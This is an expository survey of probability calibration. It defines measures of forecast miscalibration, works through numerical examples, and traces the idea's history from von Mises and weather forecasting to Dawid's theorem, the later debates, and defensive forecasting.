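# Calibrated probability forecasting, from matching observed frequencies to defensive forecasting

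## The forecasting game and how calibration is measured

A weather forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain, on about 70% of the days to which she gives 70%, and so on for every probability she uses. The idea took shape in meteorology. Doctors now apply the same check to estimates of disease risk, and machine-learning researchers apply it to the probabilities a classifier attaches to its answers. Calibration is useful because it lets us test probabilities against records. If it rains on 80 of 100 days that were each given a 30% chance of rain, that is strong evidence against the forecasts, although a single wet day would not be.

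In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the weather does, without knowing any meteorology. In defensive forecasting, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005, the forecaster achieves a closely related goal more simply, by choosing each probability to offset the errors accumulated so far. An exact statement of these results must specify what the forecaster knows, what the opponent may do, and how to measure miscalibration.

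### The game

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe forecasting as a game between two players, a forecaster and an adversary, whom they call Reality. On each of the rounds $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$ the players make three moves:

1. The adversary announces side information $x_t$.
2. The forecaster announces a probability $p_t$ between 0 and 1.
3. The adversary announces the outcome $y_t$, which is either 0 or 1.

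In the weather example, $y_t = 1$ means rain. The side information can be anything that might be relevant to the outcome, such as the season, this morning's air pressure or the whole record up to yesterday. It can also be empty. None of the measures defined below depends on the side information. Both players remember every earlier move.

These rules do not require the outcomes to be random. Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* contrasts this approach with two older ways of studying prediction. Statistical learning theory assumes that the data are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The theory of prediction with expert advice drops that assumption, and the forecaster's goal is only to do almost as well as the best strategy in some comparison class. The forecasting game uses neither a distribution nor a comparison class, and forecasts are judged only by how well they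 agree with the outcomes.

The game's difficulty depends on what the adversary knows when choosing $y_t$. An oblivious adversary fixes the entire sequence of outcomes before the first round. Weather is a natural example, since forecasts do not affect whether it rains. An adaptive adversary can see all earlier forecasts and outcomes, but not the current forecast. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) uses both types of adversary, and with either type, the current forecast and outcome are in effect chosen simultaneously.

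A stronger adversary also sees $p_t$ before choosing $y_t$. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) calls this the leaky version of the game. It suits events that somebody controls. For example, a finance minister may read the published odds of a tax rise before deciding on the tax. Vovk and his co-authors allow this adversary from the start, as does the tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025). A guarantee against this adversary also holds against an adaptive one, and a guarantee against an adaptive adversary holds against an oblivious one.

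These distinctions disappear if the forecaster follows a deterministic rule that the adversary knows. Even an oblivious adversary can then work out every forecast in advance and choose the outcomes that do the most damage. The distinctions matter only when the forecaster draws each forecast at random and the adversary does not see the result before choosing the outcome.

### Four measures of error

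The difference $y_t - p_t$ between outcome and forecast is the residual of round $t$. A record of $T$ rounds is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ that the forecaster used, the residuals of the rounds with that forecast add up to zero:

$$\sum_{t:\,p_t = p} (y_t - p) = 0.$$

This is the same as saying that a fraction $p$ of those rounds had outcome 1. Finite records seldom satisfy this condition exactly, if only because chance alone makes frequencies differ from the true probabilities, so we need a measure of how far a record falls short. Researchers have proposed so many measures that *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) compares their growth to the Cambrian explosion. Most of the theory uses four of them.

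To see how they differ, suppose a forecaster said 30% on ten days, of which four were rainy, and 70% on ten other days, of which six were rainy. The expected numbers of rainy days were three and seven, so the residuals add up to $+1$ in the 30% group and $-1$ in the 70% group.

**The l1 calibration error** adds up the residuals separately for each forecast value, drops the signs, and totals the results:

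$$\sum_{p} \Big| \sum_{t:\,p_t = p} (y_t - p) \Big|.$$

For the twenty days it is $1 + 1 = 2$. Machine-learning papers usually divide by the number of rounds $T$ and call the result the expected calibration error, which here is $2/20 = 0.1$. The cumulative form is more convenient for games because we can ask how fast it must grow with $T$.

**The calibration score** squares the gaps instead. Write $\bar y(p)$ for the fraction of rounds with outcome 1 among those where the forecast was $p$. The definition in Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, is

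$$\mathcal K = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(p_t - \bar y(p_t)\big)^2 .$$

On all twenty days the forecast is 0.1 away from the frequency in its group (0.3 against 0.4, and 0.7 against 0.6), so the calibration score $\mathcal K$ is 0.01. The averaged l1 error $E$ satisfies $E^2 \le \mathcal K \le E$, so the two measures always tend to zero together. In the example $\mathcal K$ is exactly $E^2$ because all the gaps are equal.

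**The smooth calibration error** pools residuals from neighbouring forecasts. It goes back to Sham Kakade and Dean Foster, who called the idea weak calibration. Let $f$ be a test function, that is, a rule giving each forecast value a weight, positive or negative. The weights must lie between $-1$ and $1$, and $f$ must have slope at most 1, so that two forecasts a distance $d$ apart receive weights that differ by at most $d$. The smooth error is the largest weighted sum of residuals that any such function can produce:

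$$\max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t).$$

For the twenty days the sum reduces to $f(0.3) - f(0.7)$. The slope condition limits this difference to at most 0.4, and the straight line $f(p) = 0.5 - p$ reaches that limit, so the smooth error is 0.4. Removing only the slope condition gives the l1 error, which is 2 here because $f$ can then be $+1$ at 0.3 and $-1$ at 0.7.

**The calibration distance** is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make the record perfectly calibrated:

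$$\min_{q} \sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t - q_t|, \qquad \text{with } q_1, \dots, q_T \text{ perfectly calibrated for the same outcomes.}$$

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, defined the distance from calibration for a fixed distribution of cases and proposed it as the ground truth for judging other measures. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, extended it to the forecasting game, in the cumulative form given here.

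Changing every 0.3 to 0.4 and every 0.7 to 0.6 would make the twenty-day record calibrated, with a total change of $20 \times 0.1 = 2$ in the forecasts. Swapping the forecasts of one rainy day in the 30% group and one dry day in the 70% group would also make it calibrated, with a total change of only $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. The 30% group would then have three rainy days out of ten, and the 70% group would have seven out of ten.

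No repair can change the forecasts by less than 0.8 in total. Whenever a 30% day and a 70% day end up with the same forecast, their two changes add up to at least 0.4, so two such pairs with no day in common bring the total to at least 0.8. If a repair has no such pair, the total change is at least 2. If it has only one, nine days from one original group share forecasts only with each other. The number of rainy days among those nine differs from the sum of their original forecasts by at least 0.3, so their forecasts must change by at least that much. The pair adds at least 0.4 and the remaining days at least 0.1, so the total is again at least 0.8.

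Longer records need a systematic search, because every way of sorting the rounds into groups yields a perfectly calibrated set of forecasts, in which each group's forecast is its observed frequency. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) gives a search method whose running time grows as $T^4$. Rainy days are interchangeable with each other, as are dry days, so the search can keep the days of each kind in the order of their original forecasts. If the cases carry unequal weights, they are no longer interchangeable, and exact computation is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. The smooth error is easier to compute, since it needs only a standard linear program.

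### How the measures bound one another

For every record,

$$\tfrac12 \times \text{smooth error} \;\le\; \text{calibration distance} \;\le\; \text{l1 error}.$$

In the example these numbers are 0.2, 0.8 and 2. The right-hand inequality holds because replacing each forecast by the frequency observed with it always gives a calibrated record, and the total change equals the l1 error. For the left-hand inequality, moving a single forecast by $d$ changes its weight $f(p_t)$ and its residual by at most $d$ each, so its term in the smooth error changes by at most $2d$. In a perfectly calibrated record the weighted sum is zero whatever the weights. If changes of total size $D$ make a record calibrated, the weighted sum in the original record was therefore at most $2D$.

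In the other direction, the l1 error has no upper bound in terms of the distance, as the next examples show, and the smooth error limits the distance only loosely. Qiao and Zheng picture each day as a unit of mass placed at its forecast on the line from 0 to 1 and marked rainy or dry. A repair moves the masses until the rainy share at every occupied point equals the point's position. The smooth error's limit is loose because the calibration distance requires each day to move in one piece. If days may be split, the minimum total movement, measured as mass times distance, is what Błasiok and colleagues call the lower distance, and it is within a factor of two of the smooth error in either direction. For the twenty-day record, one can move $10/7$ of a rainy day from 0.3 to 0.5 and $10/7$ of a dry day from 0.7 to 0.5. The total movement is then $2 \times \tfrac{10}{7} \times 0.2 = \tfrac47$,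 or about 0.57, instead of 0.8.

Splitting days can reduce the distance by much more, even in a record of four rounds. Suppose the forecaster says 0.49 twice and 0.51 twice, and each pair has one outcome of each kind. If only whole days can be moved, the smallest repair moves all four forecasts to 0.5, a total distance of 0.04. If days can be split, moving about a twenty-fifth of a day from each side to 0.5 is enough, and the total distance is below 0.0008. Błasiok and colleagues proved that, per round, the calibration distance is at most four times the square root of the lower distance. Qiao and Zheng added a bound better suited to long games, showing that the cumulative distance exceeds the lower distance by at most a constant times $\sqrt T$. A forecaster who keeps the smooth error down to the order of $\sqrt T$ therefore keeps the calibration distance down to that order too.

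### Small changes to the forecasts

Suppose rain falls on exactly half of $T$ days and the forecaster says 50% every day. The l1 error and the calibration score are both zero. If the forecaster instead shifts each day's forecast by a different tiny amount, no two days share a forecast, so each day forms its own group, with a frequency of 0 or 1 and a residual of about $1/2$ in absolute value. The l1 error rises to about $T/2$ and the calibration score to about $1/4$, although nobody acting on the forecasts could notice the shifts.

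The calibration distance and the smooth error barely change. Moving every forecast back to 50% restores calibration, so the calibration distance is at most the sum of these shifts, and the smooth error is at most twice that sum. In general, changing the forecasts by a total of $D$ changes the calibration distance by at most $D$ and the smooth error by at most $2D$. The l1 error and the calibration score have no such bounds.

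This robustness can hide useful information in the forecasts. Foster and Hart give the example of a forecaster who says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Overall, 90 of the 300 days are rainy, exactly 30%, but the forecasts separate mostly dry days from mostly wet ones, with the slightly higher figure on the dry days. The l1 error is about 100 and the smooth error about 0.02. Foster and Hart regard the ordinary score as "overly fastidious" for keeping the two figures apart. That is reasonable if the forecasts are for people who cannot tell 29.99% from 30.01%. But someone who could tell them apart would have learned a great deal about which days would be rainy, and a small smooth error does not show this.

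| Record | l1 error | Calibration score | Smooth error | Calibration distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty days at 30% or 70% | 2 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 days, half rainy, all at 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same 1,000 days, each forecast shifted by a different amount, at most one millionth | about 500 | about 0.25 | at most 0.002 | at most 0.001 |
| 300 days at 30.01% or 29.99% | about 100 | about 0.125 | about 0.02 | at most 0.03 |

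### Grouping forecasts into bins

The usual way to handle scattered forecasts is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, add up the residuals within each bin, and sum the absolute values of the bin totals. A forecaster who uses only round figures, such as multiples of 10%, has already grouped the forecasts. Binning extends the l1 idea to forecasts that never repeat, but the result depends on where the bin edges lie.

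Błasiok and colleagues show how strongly the binned error can depend on the choice of bins, using a variant of the half-rainy example in which the forecasts are slightly above 50% on rainy days and slightly below 50% on dry days. Ten equal bins have an edge at 50% that separates the rainy days from the dry days, and the binned error over 1,000 days is about 500. With eleven equal bins, 50% lies in the middle of a bin, so the residuals cancel and the binned error is zero. Błasiok and colleagues also cite two studies in which a different number of bins changed which of two machine-learning models was judged better calibrated.

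Wide bins can also hide errors. A single bin covering the whole range checks only whether the total number of rainy days matches the sum of the forecasts. The twenty-day record passes that check because the forecasts add up to ten and there were ten rainy days.

Błasiok and colleagues recommend adding the width of the bins to the result. In cumulative terms,

$$\text{calibration distance} \;\le\; \text{binned error} \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{width of the bin containing } p_t .$$

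Within a bin, one can move every forecast to the bin's rain frequency. Moving each forecast to the bin's average forecast shifts it by at most the bin's width, and moving from that average to the frequency contributes the binned error. For the twenty-day record, a single bin gives the bound $0 + 20 = 20$, which is too loose to be useful. Bins of width 0.1 that put the two forecast values in separate bins give $2 + 2 = 4$. Narrower bins bring the bound down towards 2, the l1 error, but never to the true distance of 0.8.

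They also advise shifting all the edges together by a random amount. Two forecasts a distance $d$ apart then land in different bins with probability at most $d$ divided by the bin width, so the error, averaged over the shifts, no longer jumps when the forecasts change slightly. Soft bin edges also prevent these jumps. Vovk replaces the interval around a forecast value with a weight that is 1 well inside the interval, 0 well outside it, and falls linearly in between. This weight is a continuous test function, like those in the smooth error, but a narrow interval needs steeper sides than the smooth error allows.

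### Scoring rules and regret

Calibration concerns groups of forecasts, whereas a scoring rule assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, $\frac1T \sum_t (p_t - y_t)^2$. If the true chance of rain is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has expected penalty $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$. The Brier score is 0.25 for the twenty-day record, and the calibration score is one of its two parts.

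Regret judges actions instead of forecasts. If a person takes action $a_t$ on round $t$ and suffers the loss $\ell(a_t, y_t)$, the regret is the total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight:

$$\max_{a} \sum_{t} \big[\ell(a_t, y_t) - \ell(a, y_t)\big].$$

Swap regret is a stricter standard because it compares your performance with that of the best rule of the form "whenever you did $a$, do $b$ instead". Someone who carried an umbrella on some days and left it at home on others has low swap regret only if they would not have done much better by leaving it at home on all the days they carried it, or by carrying it on all the days they left it at home.

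## How matching frequencies became a standard for forecasters

It is not obvious why a forecast of rain for a single day should agree with the frequency of rain over many days. People have given very different answers over the past century, the simplest of which makes the two agree by definition.

### Probability as a frequency

The mathematician Richard von Mises proposed in 1919 that a probability is a frequency. On his view, the probability of heads is the limit of the proportion of heads over endless tosses of the same coin, and a single toss has no probability.

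A sequence can have a limiting frequency without being random. In the sequence heads, tails, heads, tails and so on, half the tosses are heads, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict every toss. Von Mises therefore required the frequency to stay the same in every subsequence that can be picked out by a place-selection rule, which decides whether to include a toss before its result is known and may use the results of all earlier tosses. He called a sequence with this property a collective. The alternating sequence is not a collective, because the rule "take every toss that follows a tail" picks out only heads.

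The statistician Philip Dawid notes in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004) that the original definition was not mathematically watertight. The problem is the word "every", because for any sequence of tosses, some list of places contains exactly the tosses that land heads. If that list counts as a rule, no sequence is random. Mathematicians repaired the definition by allowing only a limited set of rules, such as those a computer program could carry out. But Jean Ville showed in 1939 that even then, selection rules miss some patterns that a gambler could exploit.

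The selection rules proved more useful to forecasters than the definition of probability, because nobody can repeat tomorrow's weather. In 1968, Harry Roberts suggested defining the chance of rain as its frequency on days that are identical to tomorrow in all relevant respects. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, doubts that such a selection means anything in practice, or that different forecasters would agree on it.

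### Checking the weather forecasters

Meteorologists avoided this difficulty by grouping days by forecast instead of by weather conditions. Two days with a 30% forecast go in the same group even if one was stormy and the other mild. Nobody then needs to know the "true" chance of rain on either day.

In 1950 Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, published the Brier score, which became the usual measure of a weather forecaster's performance. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen explains in *Calibration* (1983) that the score rewards both calibration and informativeness, meaning forecasts close to 0% or 100%. By 1967, when Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein reviewed the subject, meteorologists had several criteria for judging probability forecasts. Many meteorologists called calibration "reliability".

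The question became practical in 1965, when the US weather service began attaching rain probabilities to its public forecasts nationwide. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew on routine forecasts and experiments and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. For temperature, the forecasters gave intervals, a method that Murphy and Winkler (1974) had tried earlier in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*. A forecaster might say that tomorrow's high in Denver has a 75% probability of falling between 63 and 67°F. Such intervals are calibrated if three quarters of them contain the actual temperature.

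Meteorologists treated agreement with observed frequencies as a minimum requirement, one that a forecaster could fail to meet. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the probability every day is also calibrated, as Dawid points out, but tells the public nothing about which days will be wet.

### Overconfidence in the laboratory

Psychologists applied the same check to people with no experience of forecasting. *Calibration of Probabilities*, by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, reviews this research. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) describes a common form of the experiment. People choose between two answers, for example whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then state a probability between 50% and 100% that they chose correctly. The experimenter bins the answers by stated probability and plots each bin's average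 stated probability against its proportion of correct answers. A calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal.

Most people's probabilities do not match the observed frequencies. On hard tests, where people get about 60% of the answers right, their probabilities tend to be too high. On easy tests, where they get about 80% right, their probabilities tend to be too low. A plausible explanation is that people expect a certain level of difficulty and adjust too little. Someone whose probabilities average 70% on both tests would be ten points overconfident on the hard one and ten points underconfident on the easy one. The amount of overconfidence in such a study therefore depends partly on how the experimenter chose the questions.

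Changing the procedure did not help much. *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983) had people compare how much they knew about different questions and relied less on numerical answers, but their confidence hardly changed. Training worked better, and subjects in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) improved with as few as three sessions. The improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the subjects had already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

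Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. Kadane and Fischhoff think such prompt, unambiguous feedback is the best way to make people calibrated. Feedback also affects whether a rational person should expect to be calibrated.

Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and you think both equally likely. If you must forecast 1,000 tosses in advance, you should give each a 50% chance of heads, even though you know that either all of them or none will be heads. These forecasts are reasonable but certain to be badly calibrated. If you instead see each toss before forecasting the next, you say 50% for the first toss and then correctly say 0% or 100% for all the others.

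Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people whose beliefs are consistent, and who learn the outcome of each event before forecasting the next, always expect to be calibrated. Without feedback, they expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, had argued that people unsure of their own calibration never regard any two events as independent. If many of the events they gave a 50% chance turn out to be true, they learn something about the others they gave 50%, even if one concerns the height of the Eiffel Tower and another the freezing point of mercury.

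A poor record on a general-knowledge test without feedback therefore does not prove that a person's beliefs were inconsistent. Kadane and Lichtenstein still thought the overconfidence in these studies was probably real, but suspected that efforts to train people to be calibrated were misplaced.

### Dawid's theorem

In the Bayesian view, a probability is a person's degree of belief. The basic requirement is coherence, which means that nobody should regard as fair a combination of bets that is certain to lose money. Bruno de Finetti showed that coherent degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who receives feedback must also expect their probabilities to match observed frequencies, even though coherence is defined without reference to frequencies.

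His forecaster has a probability distribution $\Pi$ over everything that he might ever observe. Before each round he takes account of all he has learned so far, and his forecast $p_t$ is the probability that $\Pi$ then gives to $y_t = 1$. To test him, we pick out some of the rounds. Let $\xi_t = 1$ if we include round $t$ and $\xi_t = 0$ if we leave it out. The selection is admissible if we decide on each round before its outcome, using only what the forecaster knows by then. That includes the forecast itself. Let $n_T = \xi_1 + \dots + \xi_T$ be the number of rounds selected so far. The theorem states that for any admissible selection, with $\Pi$-probability one,

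$$\text{if } n_T \to \infty, \quad\text{then}\quad \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t\,(y_t - p_t) \to 0 .$$

The forecaster is certain that, if days continue to be selected forever, the gap between the observed frequency on those days and his average forecast for them will shrink toward zero.

The usual test of calibration selects the days with a forecast close to 30% and checks whether it rained on about 30% of them. We could equally select Mondays, or the days after rain. These selections work like von Mises's place-selection rules, except that the probabilities may change from day to day. We cannot use a day's outcome to decide whether to select it, since we could then select only dry days and force the frequency of rain to zero.

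The proof follows the selected rounds in order. Let $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$ be their residuals, and consider the running total

$$U_n = r_1 + \frac{r_2}{2} + \frac{r_3}{3} + \dots + \frac{r_n}{n}.$$

Before each selected round the forecaster expects a residual of zero, because $p_t$ is his own expectation of $y_t$. He therefore expects the total to stay where it is. A quantity with this property is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The variance of a 0-or-1 outcome is at most $1/4$, so the variance of $U_n$ never exceeds

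$$\frac14\left(1 + \frac1{2^2} + \frac1{3^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41 .$$

A martingale whose variance stays below a fixed limit converges with probability one. If $U_n$ converges, the average residual must tend to zero. If the average stayed near 0.1, for example, $U_n$ would grow without limit, roughly like $0.1 \ln n$. The same argument shows that the gap between frequency and average forecast shrinks faster than $n^{-\alpha}$ for every $\alpha$ below $1/2$.

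The freedom to choose the selection matters, as one of Dawid's examples shows. A forecaster treats the weather as a series of tosses of one coin and starts by considering every possible bias of the coin equally likely. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, his forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. If the frequency of rain settles to 50%, so does his forecast, and he is calibrated in the usual sense. But if it rains on 80% of the days after a rainy day and on 20% of the days after a dry one, he still forecasts about 50% on the days after rain, and selecting those days reveals the error.

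### Certain of being calibrated

The theorem describes what the forecaster believes, and he may be wrong. Dawid thought this raised a serious problem for coherence. He illustrated the problem with a result from an unpublished 1962 paper by John Pratt.

Each day a forecaster states his median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, the value he thinks the temperature is equally likely to exceed or not. Because he gives exceeding it a probability of 50% whatever has happened before, he must regard the successive results as independent tosses of a fair coin. If the temperature exceeds the median on at least 80 of the first 100 days, he has seen an event to which he gave a probability of less than one in a billion. He may well respond by raising his medians, but he must remain just as certain that the new ones will be right. In Dawid's words, he must "completely discount the possibility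 that he might be miscalibrated".

No sensible forecaster is certain of being well calibrated. Dawid appealed to what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that one should not give probability zero to something that could happen. Dawid allowed exceptions for events that we can ignore in practice, such as a dart hitting one exactly specified point. But miscalibration is common, so it is hard to accept a theory that requires forecasters to give it probability zero.

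Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as doctors treat a computer program for diagnosis, and modify or replace them if their record is bad. He admitted that this is incoherent and isn't guaranteed to give better results. Forecasters could keep both coherence and calibration only with a distribution that monitored its own record and stayed calibrated whatever happened. Dawid doubted that such a distribution could exist, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none does.

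Joseph Kadane, who commented on the paper in the same issue of the journal, accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. He argued that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, though likely to be proved wrong within days. Kadane also pointed out that no finite record contradicts a statement about a limit. To write down $\Pi$, the forecaster would have to anticipate every future observation and scientific discovery, and decide in advance how to respond to each. Anyone who had done this would have no reason to change his mind when one of those possibilities came about.

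Kadane's point about limits does not remove the problem, since Pratt's example needs only 100 days. His point about writing down $\Pi$ is stronger, because it suggests that the paradox concerns an idealised person. Real people's stated probabilities only approximate what they think, and someone who changes them after a bad record may only be admitting that the approximation was poor. That is close to what Dawid recommended, although Kadane would not call it a failure of coherence.

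Lad (1984), in *The calibration question*, went further in defending coherence. He argued that a limiting frequency doesn't determine the probability of any particular event, and proposed treating calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. In this sense every coherent opinion is well calibrated. Someone with a bad record may blame bad luck, but must weigh that against the possibility that they knew too little. Lad's definition cannot distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one, since Kadane's believer in rain on odd-numbered days counts as well calibrated, just as an experienced meteorologist does.

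Dawid later based his own view on the gap between belief and fact. De Finetti had shown that someone who thinks the order of a series of coin tosses is irrelevant must believe that the frequency of heads will approach a limit. But, as Dawid wrote in 2004, this belief cannot make the coin behave that way. He proposed treating a probability model as a scientific theory in Karl Popper's sense, one that observation can refute but never prove. If the model gives probability one to calibration on certain days, and the forecasts clearly fail there, that failure discredits the model whether or not anyone believed it.

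### Can forecasters correct themselves?

Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days to which you gave a 30% chance. Dawid argued that a coherent forecaster with feedback cannot correct this by saying 20% whenever inclined to say 30%, because that would mean giving two different probabilities to the same event. Looking at your record could not justify the change, because a sequential forecaster already knew the record when arriving at 30%.

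Even without feedback, there is another obstacle to correcting your probabilities by replacing each probability $p$ with $f(p)$, where $f$ is your calibration curve. Kadane and Fischhoff prove that if both the old and the new probabilities obey the laws of probability, $f$ cannot change anything. For example, if you divide tomorrow's possible maximum temperatures into ten ranges that you consider equally likely, each has probability 10%. The ten corrected probabilities all equal $f(10\%)$ and must add up to 100%, so $f(10\%) = 10\%$. An event made up of three of the ranges had probability 30%, and its corrected probability must be three times 10%, so $f(30\%) = 30\%$. The same reasoning with $n$ ranges covers every fraction $k/n$. Kadane and Lichtenstein had given an early version of this result, as had Teddy Seidenfeld in a 1985 paper on calibration and scoring rules.

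Adjusting each probability separately can make the total differ from 100%, though this is easy to miss when there are only two outcomes. A rule that moves every probability part of the way towards 50% might change 80% for rain and 20% for no rain to 70% and 30%, which still add up to 100%. But if three outcomes are equally likely, the same rule raises each probability above a third, so the total exceeds 100%.

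The proof assumes that the correction depends only on the stated probability. A forecaster who habitually exaggerates the chance of rain can still lower 80% to 70% for rain and raise 20% to 30% for dry weather, while leaving temperature forecasts alone. The proof also assumes that the original probabilities were coherent, but the ones people give in experiments may often be incoherent. Correcting those might make them more useful. However, Kadane and Fischhoff warn that a correction learned on a hard test would lower people's probabilities on an easy one, where those probabilities are already too low. They recommend helping people give better probabilities in the first place.

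Neither argument rules out correcting somebody else's forecasts, because coherence applies to one person's beliefs. If you know that it rains on 20% of the days when a certain forecaster says 30%, you can treat her forecast as evidence, like a barometer reading, and believe 20% yourself, even if it would be incoherent for her to make the same correction. David Cox proposed recalibrating forecasts this way in 1958.

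### Forecasts that must agree

If calibration is only a check on beliefs, two people with very different beliefs might both pass it. But Dawid (1985) showed, in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, that two sequences of forecasts for the same outcomes must agree in the limit if both meet his strict calibration criterion.

The argument uses the disagreement between the two forecasters as a selection rule. Suppose one forecaster gives $p_t$ and the other $q_t$, and we select the days on which $p_t$ is at least ten points higher than $q_t$. Anyone who knows both forecasts can do this before the outcome. On the selected days, the average of $p_t$ exceeds the average of $q_t$ by at least ten points. If there were infinitely many such days, both averages would have to approach the observed frequency, which is impossible with that gap, so there can be only finitely many. The same argument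 applies when $q_t$ is the higher forecast and to any smaller gap, so the difference between the forecasts tends to zero.

Dawid regards the values on which such forecasts agree as the correct, objective probabilities for the sequence. Unlike von Mises's probabilities, they do not require repeated trials of the same event, and they may change every day. They depend on the information that forecasters and selection rules may use, which Dawid calls the information base. Suppose that past weather gives no clue to tomorrow's and that it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of days with falling air pressure and 20% of the rest. If the base contains only past weather, the correct forecast is always 50%. If it also includes air pressure, the correct forecast is 80% or 20%, and a constant 50% fails when a selection rule picks the days with falling pressure.

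This theorem comes closer than von Mises's definition to explaining how a single day can have a probability that is not just somebody's opinion. But it guarantees agreement only in the long run, which no finite number of days affects, so both forecasters can still say anything about tomorrow. It also shows that calibrated forecasts agree if they exist, but not how to produce them.

### The laws of probability from frequencies

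Van Fraassen started from the view that probability is frequency. Bayesians had a good argument that personal judgements should obey the laws of probability, since anyone who breaks those laws will accept bets that are certain to lose. Frequentists had no comparable argument about personal judgements. John Maynard Keynes had objected that if people base their probabilities on the frequencies in whatever class of cases comes to mind, nothing ensures that those probabilities will be consistent with one another.

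In an example from van Fraassen, a person gives precipitation in Toronto today a probability of 1/5 because, according to the almanac, about one day in five there has precipitation. Asked about snow, the same person looks out at a cold, overcast December day and says 1/3. But snow is a kind of precipitation, so it cannot be more likely than precipitation.

To explain why this is irrational, van Fraassen asked when somebody's probabilities could be calibrated. Suppose the person gives the same probabilities on further days, 1/5 for precipitation and 1/3 for snow. Snow cannot be more frequent than precipitation on those days, but its probability is higher by 2/15, so at least one of the two probabilities must differ from its frequency by 1/15 or more, whatever the weather. Van Fraassen called probabilities frequency coherent if imaginable further cases would bring them arbitrarily close to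 calibration, and he proved that probabilities are frequency coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability. His proof that frequency coherent probabilities obey these laws resembles the Toronto example. To prove the converse, he imagined an urn filled with cases in proportions that approximate the given probabilities.

The argument depends on judging each kind of event separately. Suppose someone gives 30% to rain, 50% to rain or snow, and 30% to rain, snow or hail on each of 100 days, and the actual frequencies are 0%, 50% and 60%. If we pool all 200 forecasts of 30%, 60 of the events happen, which is 30%. The forecasts then count as perfectly calibrated, even though they make "rain, snow or hail" less likely than "rain or snow", which is impossible.

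The argument also depends on asking both questions about every imagined day. The person in Toronto could object that 1/5 was the right frequency for days in general and 1/3 for cold, overcast days in December. Van Fraassen replies that the choice of which class of days to use is hidden, often even from the person judging, and only the stated probabilities can be evaluated. His reply is reasonable if those probabilities are all meant to express an opinion about today. But possible calibration is a weak standard, because a person who gives a 99% chance of rain every day in the Sahara is still frequency coherent, and also coherent in de Finetti's sense.

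### Probabilities as outputs of prediction methods

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, asks for actual calibration on finite sets of events. In this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. A weather model, for example, uses temperature and air pressure but ignores the state of the economy. Even the probabilities for a roulette wheel depend on which features the method ignores. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the outcome of a spin better than the usual equal chances, and they used it in casinos. Höltgen therefore holds that there are no true probabilities to discover and judges methods by how useful they are for a given purpose.

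A method is useful when its predictions add up to the number of events that happen. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes you one unit of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without one causes three. If the chance of rain is $p$, your expected annoyance is $1-p$ if you carry the umbrella and $3p$ if you leave it at home, so carrying it is better when $p$ is above 25%. Suppose also that it rains on two of ten days with a forecast of 20%, and on six of ten days with a forecast of 60%. You leave the umbrella at home on the first ten days and carry it on the others. The total annoyance expected from the forecasts is $10 \times 0.6 + 10 \times 0.4 = 10$, and the actual total is $2 \times 3 + 4 \times 1 = 10$.

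Höltgen proves that this always works if the predictions are calibrated on each set of events that matter equally to you. Here it would be enough for the forecasts to add up correctly over the days above 25% and over the days below it. People with different costs would have different thresholds, so a forecaster who serves all of them needs to be calibrated at every forecast value. This gives a practical reason for the ordinary definition of calibration. If the costs also varied with the wind or the day of the week, the forecasts would have to be calibrated on more sets. Comparing every possible combination of daily decisions would require perfect forecasts.

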